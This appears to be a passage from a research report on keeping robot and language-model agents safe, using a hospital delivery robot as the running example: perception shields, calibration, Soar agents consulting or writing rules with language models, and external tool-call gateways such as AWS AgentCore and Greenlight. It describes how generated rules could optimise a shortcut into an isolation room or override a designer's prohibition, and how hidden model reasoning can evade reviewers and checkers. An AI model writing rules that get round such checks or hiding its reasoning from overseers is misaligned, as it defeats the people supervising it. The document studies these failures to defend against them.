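The calculation could also mislead a robot whose symbols are uncertain, because it multiplies the safety probabilities of the individual steps. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that a corridor is closed for isolation, and the robot needs ten steps to drive along it. The product is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. But all ten steps depend on the same fact, so the real chance that the trip is safe is 0.97. Here the error only makes the robot too cautious.

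### Shields for what the robot cannot observe

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) takes a stricter approach. Its shield keeps a list of every state the agent could be in, given its past actions and observations. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation afterwards, whichever of these states is the true one. The designer has to specify which events are possible but not how likely they are.

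This would solve the hospital robot's problem with the hidden sign. If a trolley covers the sign, both "ordinary room" and "isolation room" stay on the list, so the shield blocks entry.

Carr and colleagues tested the method on six grid-based problems, such as reaching a goal without colliding with other robots whose positions are uncertain. They also switched the shield off after 1,000 training episodes to see what the agent had learned. The table gives the average number of violations across the six problems over 5,000 episodes for one learning algorithm.

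| Condition | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield worked as expected from the proof. Phasing it out taught the agent to avoid most, but not all, violations without it. Agents given the list of possible states but no shield still made unsafe choices.

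The list does not record how likely each state is. If the camera could ever mistake an isolation sign for an ordinary one, a reading of "ordinary room" would not remove "isolation room" from the list, and the robot would never enter any room. This would happen whether the camera made the mistake once in a million readings or half the time.

Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) use a shorter list in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. They adjust the recognition network to return a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99 per cent. The shield allows an action only if it is safe for every label in the set. The robot would enter a room if the set contained only "ordinary room" and wait if it also contained "isolation room". In a case study of an aircraft taxiing system, this shield lowered the probability of reaching an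 unsafe state compared with shields that assume perfect perception.

The 99 per cent is an average over all images, so the error rate may be higher for the dangerous ones. If 100 of 1,000 doors lead to isolation rooms, the network may give a wrong set for 10 doors and still meet the target. All 10 could lead to isolation rooms, and the robot would then enter a tenth of those rooms.

Small risks also add up, even when perception is perfect. For that case, Scarbro and colleagues prove that if a shield limits the risk of each action to λ, the total risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With a limit of 1 per cent per action and 100 steps, this bound is 63 per cent. The actual risk may be far lower, but the proof does not guarantee it.

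The method also requires the test images to be typical of those the robot will meet. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a change in the robot's behaviour can break this condition. If the robot learns a route with more isolation rooms, it meets a different mix of doors. They therefore estimate the error rate for each type of room separately, and use a range for each rate because the test data are limited. Their shield allows an action only if it is likely enough to be safe for every error rate in the range.

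Suppose one room in ten is an isolation room, and the network labels 97 per cent of ordinary rooms correctly. In a test, it labelled 3 of 100 isolation rooms "ordinary room". After reading "ordinary room", the chance that the robot is at an isolation room is

0.1 × 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9 × 0.97) ≈ 0.34 per cent

However, a test with 3 errors in 100 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 8.5 per cent (the top of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate the chance would be 0.97 per cent, just below the threshold, so the robot may enter. If developers had tested only 30 isolation rooms and found one error, the true rate could be as high as 17 per cent. The chance would then be 1.9 per cent, and the robot would have to wait. More testing would let the robot enter more rooms, even if the network did not improve.

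Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four simulated problems, including aircraft taxiing and balancing a pole on a cart. They report that the method and its variants improved safety over earlier methods, and that Carr and colleagues' shield was sometimes too cautious to be usable. The version with a full guarantee was too slow for the largest problems, and a faster version lacks that guarantee.

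### Whether the probabilities stay calibrated

Thresholds and probabilistic shields depend on calibrated probabilities, and Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee holds only while the true error rates stay within the estimated ranges. A change in lighting or weather can break these assumptions even if the robot stays the same.

Recent evidence comes mainly from self-driving cars. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a detector's stated confidence and how often it is right, for several object detectors. One detector was already badly calibrated in clear weather, with an error of 0.44. Its error rose to 0.58 at night and was above 0.53 in every kind of bad weather. Detectors from the YOLO family had low errors in both clear and bad weather. The choice of detector can therefore matter more than the weather.

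Developers can correct a network's probabilities by comparing them with its results on test images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies such corrections to systems that locate objects in three dimensions, under conditions such as snow and changed brightness. But a correction does not restore what the sensor failed to pick up. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a study in which recalibration improved a detector's confidence values in fog, but the detector was still worse at locating objects. In another study, most of a detector's errors on unfamiliar road scenes were missed objects. Both studies set their confidence thresholds using familiar data, so neither could guarantee how many objects the detector would miss in new conditions.

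Missed objects are a particular problem for a rule that makes the agent wait only when an isolation sign is highly probable, because the detector gives no probability for a sign it has not found. As with plain labels, it is safer to require evidence that the room is ordinary before the agent proceeds.

Poor calibration would also undermine the 1 per cent threshold. Suppose the network still gives each of the 180 doors with clean signs a 0.5 per cent chance of leading to an isolation room at night, but the true figure in dim light is 3 per cent. The robot would enter all 180 rooms as before, and on average 5.4 of them would be isolation rooms instead of 0.9. Including the delays at the other 20 doors, the average total penalty would be 560, nearly three times that of waiting everywhere. Recalibrating the network on night-time images would correct the probabilities but would not make the signs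 easier to read. The robot would therefore have to wait for nurses at night unless the hospital lit the doors or gave it another source of information.

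## Language models as the learned part of a rule-based agent

In the designs covered so far, the learned part of an agent supplied numbers, or labels from a list that people had chosen. A large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, can instead produce plans, facts and rules in words. This could make robots much easier to use. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) mentions Moxi, a hospital robot that delivers supplies and presses lift buttons but cannot understand nurses' instructions in ordinary language.

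However, a designer cannot list in advance everything a language model might produce, so safety depends on what checks its output before the robot acts. Suppose a nurse hands the hospital robot a package and says, "Take this to Mr Novak and let his daughter know it has arrived." Mr Novak is in room 12, which is currently an isolation room. A Soar agent could use a language model to interpret the request and then check its interpretation. The model could instead write Soar rules for the task, or control the robot while a separate program checks each action.

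### A Soar agent that consults the model

Lindes and Skiker want to build a kitchen robot that a family can teach by talking to it. A Soar agent controls the robot and stores where things are. It uses a language model to translate the family's sentences into a simpler form and to supply general knowledge, such as where people usually keep potatoes. The agent can check the model's answers against what it has stored about the kitchen, or ask a person to confirm them, before acting on them.

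In the hospital, the model might answer the nurse's request with "go to room 12, enter, put the package by the bed, message the daughter". The Soar agent would turn each step into a proposed operator. The designer's prohibition would then remove "enter", just as if a hand-written rule had proposed it, and the robot would wait outside.

This works only if the model identifies the right room. If it confuses Mr Novak with a patient in room 14, an ordinary room, the prohibition does not match and the robot delivers the medicine to the wrong person.

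Lindes and Skiker tested how well ChatGPT identifies objects from descriptions. They gave it a list showing which objects in a simulated kitchen were next to each other, then asked it which cabinet or drawer each of ten phrases referred to, using eight versions of the prompt. ChatGPT got 55 of the 80 answers right, and its accuracy varied widely between phrases.

| Phrase | Correct answers out of 8 |
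|---|---|
| The drawer next to the fridge | 8 |
| The cabinet below the sink | 8 |
| The high cabinet to the left of the microwave | 5 |
| The fourth drawer to the left of the stove | 4 |
| The second cabinet to the left of the microwave | 2 |

Some of the errors came from the prompts. In the four versions that described positions with x, y and z coordinates, 11 of the 12 answers about cabinets to the left or right of the microwave named the cabinet in the same place on the opposite side. Two of these versions did not explain that +x meant left, and the explanation in the other two, as printed, used the wrong axis for right. The language model has to interpret the agent's symbols the same way the agent does, which is a further form of the grounding problem.

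A simple check would miss these errors, because the wrong answers were real cabinets. To catch them, the agent would have to work out for itself which cabinet is second to the left. Lindes and Skiker therefore suggest that the model only translate the phrase into logical operations, and that Soar carry them out. For the nurse's request, the operations could be "find the patient called Novak, then find that patient's room". If the hospital has two patients called Novak, the search returns both, and the agent can ask the nurse which one she means. Lindes and Skiker say that unpublished experiments with this approach in another domain look promising.

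A translation can also follow the required format but change the meaning. Lindes and Skiker asked ChatGPT to rewrite a recipe for scrambled eggs using only 12 types of command, such as "pick up" and "stir". They were happy with the third version, in which "add a pinch of salt" became "Pick up salt" and "Put down salt in bowl". Both commands are valid, but a robot that followed them literally might put the whole salt container in the bowl.

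In another test, ChatGPT suggested keeping potatoes in the fridge and listed a house plant under perishable food. Lindes and Skiker propose that the agent check such advice against its memory of where it has found the object before, or ask a person. It could also act on the advice and let someone interrupt if the advice is wrong, which would be reasonable when storing potatoes but not when entering an isolation room.

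The tests measured ChatGPT's answers without these checks, so they do not show how many errors the Soar agent would catch. STARS, an earlier method from Laird's group, also filters a model's answers. According to *NL2GenSym*, the agent analyses the answers, repairs them and selects those that fit its situation.

A wrong answer that passes the checks may have a lasting effect. Lindes and Skiker intend the agent to store what it learns each time it gets help with a problem, so that it does not have to ask again. The robot could then keep using the wrong room for Mr Novak without consulting the model or repeating the check. As with sensor readings, storing the source and time of each fact would let a designer find which facts need rechecking.

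### When the model writes the rules

Instead of answering individual questions, a language model can write the agent's rules. *NL2GenSym* does this for Soar. Its test task is the water jug problem, such as measuring exactly 1 litre with a 3-litre jug and a 5-litre jug. The system works in a loop:

1. A language model called the generator receives the problem in ordinary English, notes on Soar's syntax and examples of working rules. It writes a set of Soar rules.
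2. Soar runs the rules.
3. A second language model, the critic, reads a record of the run and suggests improvements.
4. The generator writes a new version. The system adds the best rule sets to its examples.

The test set had 100 problems, including 30 hard ones that need more than ten decision cycles even with the best strategy. The table compares NL2GenSym with basic hand-written rules and with language models given one example but no critic.

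| Method | Solved, all problems | Solved, hard problems | Average cycles, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 84% | 47% | 3,390 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one example | 55% | 20% | 2,553 |
| Qwen-Max, one example | 66% | 47% | 2,593 |
| NL2GenSym with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model | 86% | 77% | 1.8 |
| NL2GenSym with Qwen-Max | 91% | 87% | 2.0 |

Without an example, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Max solved nothing. Even when given the hand-written rules as an example, they did worse than those rules. Removing the critic from NL2GenSym lowered its success rate by 23 percentage points, more than removing any other part.

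The comparison with hand-written rules is less favourable to NL2GenSym than the totals suggest. The hand-written rules had no strategy for choosing good moves, and a run counted as a failure if it took more than 500,000 cycles. Even so, they failed only on hard problems. NL2GenSym's rules were much faster, but they failed on seven of the 70 easier problems with Gemini and five with Qwen.

### Who checks a rule that the model wrote

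In NL2GenSym, Soar checks whether the generated rules run and reach the goal, and a critic judges qualities such as correctness, efficiency and readability. Neither checks for harm. Like the generator, the critic is a language model, so it may make the same mistakes.

Suppose the hospital used the same loop to write rules for deliveries, and measured success by whether the package arrived and how many cycles it took. Rules for driving straight into room 12 would score better than rules for waiting for a nurse. The critic would recommend the faster version, and the system would save it as an example for later tasks. A reinforcement learner whose reward doesn't account for infection has the same fault, but the loop would write the shortcut as a new rule instead of raising the number on an old one.

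The generator can also use Soar's strongest preferences. For one problem, it wrote rules that predicted the result of each move and prohibited any move leading back to an earlier state. For another, it wrote a rule that rejected emptying an empty jug. These rules helped with the jugs, but a ban on returning to earlier states could stop a delivery robot from going back to the pharmacy.

A generated rule could also undo a designer's restriction, either by requiring an operator that another rule rejects or by sending a drive command directly. To prevent this, the designer could run a small program that accepts only rules that propose or rank operators, and blocks any rule that requires an operator, commands the motors or changes a fact that the safety rules test. Soar's fixed syntax makes such a program fairly easy to write. With this check in place, and if every movement has to go through an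 operator that the prohibition covers, the language model's rules can make the robot slow or clumsy but cannot cancel the prohibition.

This still leaves errors that depend on meaning. For example, a generated rule might message the wrong relative, and someone would have to catch the error by reading the rule or testing it on realistic cases. NL2GenSym reports that earlier work using language models to help write ACT-R and Soar models also required people to prompt and debug repeatedly, because the language models struggled with the architectures' syntax.

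Another way to get rules from a language model would be to put it in place of CLARION's lower-level network. CLARION's extraction algorithm could then generate rules describing the model's successful actions. These rules would record what the model did, whereas a rule the model writes on request might not match its behaviour. But the extracted rules would cover only the situations the algorithm had observed, and even there they would constrain the model only if CLARION selected actions using the rules alone.

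### Checking each action from outside

Many commercial agents are not built on Soar. The language model itself selects the next action and writes a tool call, which is a structured request to another program. For the nurse's request, it might look up Mr Novak's room, direct the navigation software to drive there, and use the messaging system to text his daughter.

The simplest safeguard is to write "never enter isolation rooms" in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts. This is a soft constraint because the model may ignore it. Amazon, which sells tools for building such agents, acknowledges that the agents make mistakes with serious consequences even when developers write prompts carefully.

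The alternative is a program outside the model that checks each tool call, much like the shields described earlier. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers one in its AgentCore product. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a gateway intercepts each call and checks it against the customer's rules before allowing or refusing it. The rules are separate from the agent's code, so a security team can change them without modifying the agent.

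The gateway blocks every call by default, and each rule permits a particular call under stated conditions. The hospital could permit a command to drive to a patient's room only if the current room list marks the room as ordinary. If room 12 is not marked as ordinary, the gateway blocks a command to drive into it, whatever justification the model generates. The model could then issue a command to drive to the door instead, which a second rule permits.

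AWS says this approach can scale only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. Customers therefore write the rules in Cedar, a language that people can read and software can analyse. They can also describe a rule in ordinary English and have the service draft it in Cedar. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then checks that the draft fits the available tools, and looks for rules that are too permissive or too restrictive and conditions that can never be true.

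A newer service, AWS Greenlight, extends this process. AWS presented it at its re:Invent 2026 conference and has released it as a preview. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, a language model drafts rules from material such as a company's procedures, security standards and records of earlier tool calls. Software then looks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could reach something it should not. Before accepting a proposed rule, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Once they approve the rules, Greenlight installs them outside the agent. It can later suggest changes based on the agent's activity, and staff must approve these too.

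This process gives people a clearer role than NL2GenSym's loop does, but they may still approve a bad rule if it looks normal. For example, if the robot has been texting patients' diagnoses to relatives for a month, the records contain many such calls, and a rule drafted from them might permit the practice. A preview of blocked calls would not reveal the problem, because the rule would block none of those messages.

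### What the proof covers

ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* reports the case for Greenlight made by Matt Garman, the head of AWS. Garman said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1 per cent of its steps has only about a 35 per cent chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. (If errors are independent, the figure is nearer 37 per cent.) He said that Greenlight's mathematical logic makes it impossible for an agent to break a specified rule.

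However, Garman's calculation counts every error, while a rule engine stops only those that break a rule. Taking the package to the wrong ordinary room would break none of the hospital's rules. If one error in ten breaks a rule, and the agent always finds the right action after the gateway blocks an error, the error rate falls to 0.09 per cent and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises only from 37 to 41 per cent. Blocking those errors may be worthwhile if they are the most dangerous.

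Another AWS representative, Bice, described the guarantee more cautiously in Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, a Czech article on the launch. He said the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has specified and modelled, and called Greenlight one tool among several. A proof therefore cannot show that the hospital chose the right rules, or that the formal version of a rule means what the staff intended, which matters when a language model writes that version. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) similarly says that the quality of results from a related service, which checks a model's answers, depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

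Early evidence about Greenlight consists mostly of plans. Delta Air Lines, for example, intends to use it to verify that its agents follow company policies.

### What counts as patient data

Amazon's example of a rule for AgentCore blocks refunds of more than $1,000. This is easy to enforce because the amount is a number in the tool call. Bice's example for an airline was that an agent must never leave a passenger stranded. No tool call contains a field called "stranded", so the airline has to define it, perhaps as having no confirmed seat within 24 hours, and that definition determines which passengers the rule protects.

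The hospital has the same problem with a rule against sending patient data to anyone outside it. The tool call for the message to Mr Novak's daughter contains a phone number and text. "Your father's antibiotics have arrived" reveals something about his treatment. "The package has arrived" seems harmless, unless the number belongs to someone who does not know he is in hospital. A program has to identify which messages contain patient data before the rule can block them, just as recognition software has to label a room before a rule can keep the robot out.

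One option is to train a classifier, which may itself be a language model. Suppose the robot writes 200 messages a day to people outside the hospital, 10 of them contain patient data, and the classifier detects 95 per cent of those 10. On average, one message with patient data gets through every two days, even though the gateway enforces its rule perfectly. If the classifier also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 190 messages, the gateway blocks about four harmless ones a day.

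The hospital could avoid judging free text by letting the robot send only fixed messages, such as "Your delivery has arrived", and only to numbers the patient has approved. The gateway can check both conditions exactly. A person still has to decide which messages are harmless, but only once, in advance. The robot could then no longer answer the daughter's questions. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but it would remove most of the benefit of using a language model in an agent whose main job is to write to patients' families.

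The hospital could also track where information comes from, and treat any text the model writes after opening a patient's record as patient data. This would catch diagnoses that a classifier might miss. But the robot has to open Mr Novak's record to find his room for the delivery, so the rule would also block the harmless message to his daughter.

### Whether readable parts make an agent easier to oversee

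Some safety researchers favour building language-model agents as cognitive architectures. Eric Drexler's Open Agency Model, for example, separates the jobs of setting goals, proposing plans, evaluating them and carrying them out. A different model or person can do each job, and they communicate in text that a supervisor can read. In the hospital, one model could plan the delivery and a second could check the plan for infection risks. A third would get access to the motors only after the plan passed this check. The supervisor could change the plan at any stage, and no single model would need a long memory or full control of the robot.

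The main objection is that a capable model does most of its reasoning inside the network. The plan "wait at the door, then message the daughter" does not show which alternatives the model considered or why it rejected them. The supervisor can ask for an explanation, but the network also produces the explanation, which may leave out what determined the plan. The evaluating model may miss the same problems as the planner, especially if both are copies of the same network. The parts may also form a powerful agent together, even if no single part is one.

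How much of the reasoning stays visible depends on how much work developers leave to the model. NL2GenSym provides some evidence that visible structure helps. With it, a smaller Gemini model solved 86 per cent of the problems, while a larger one given a single example solved 55 per cent. But the smaller model also received repeated feedback, and both worked on only one kind of puzzle. Lindes and Skiker had a practical reason to give the reasoning to Soar, because ChatGPT made more mistakes when a phrase needed several steps. This reason becomes weaker as models improve. Developers may then let the model do everything in one step because that is simpler, unless they value readable steps enough to accept a more complex system.

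The objection is weaker against rules that a model writes in advance, because the network plays no further part once Soar runs them, and a designer can analyse everything that determines the robot's choices. It is stronger when the model controls the robot, because hidden reasoning then selects every action and the gateway checks only the tool calls. Those checks can prevent some harms. For example, entering an isolation room carries the same infection risk whatever the model's reasons, so the hospital can block the action without understanding them. But even an approved message to Mr Novak's daughter is wrong if the nurse has not yet taken the package. To prevent that, the gateway would need a record of the handover from a source other than the model.
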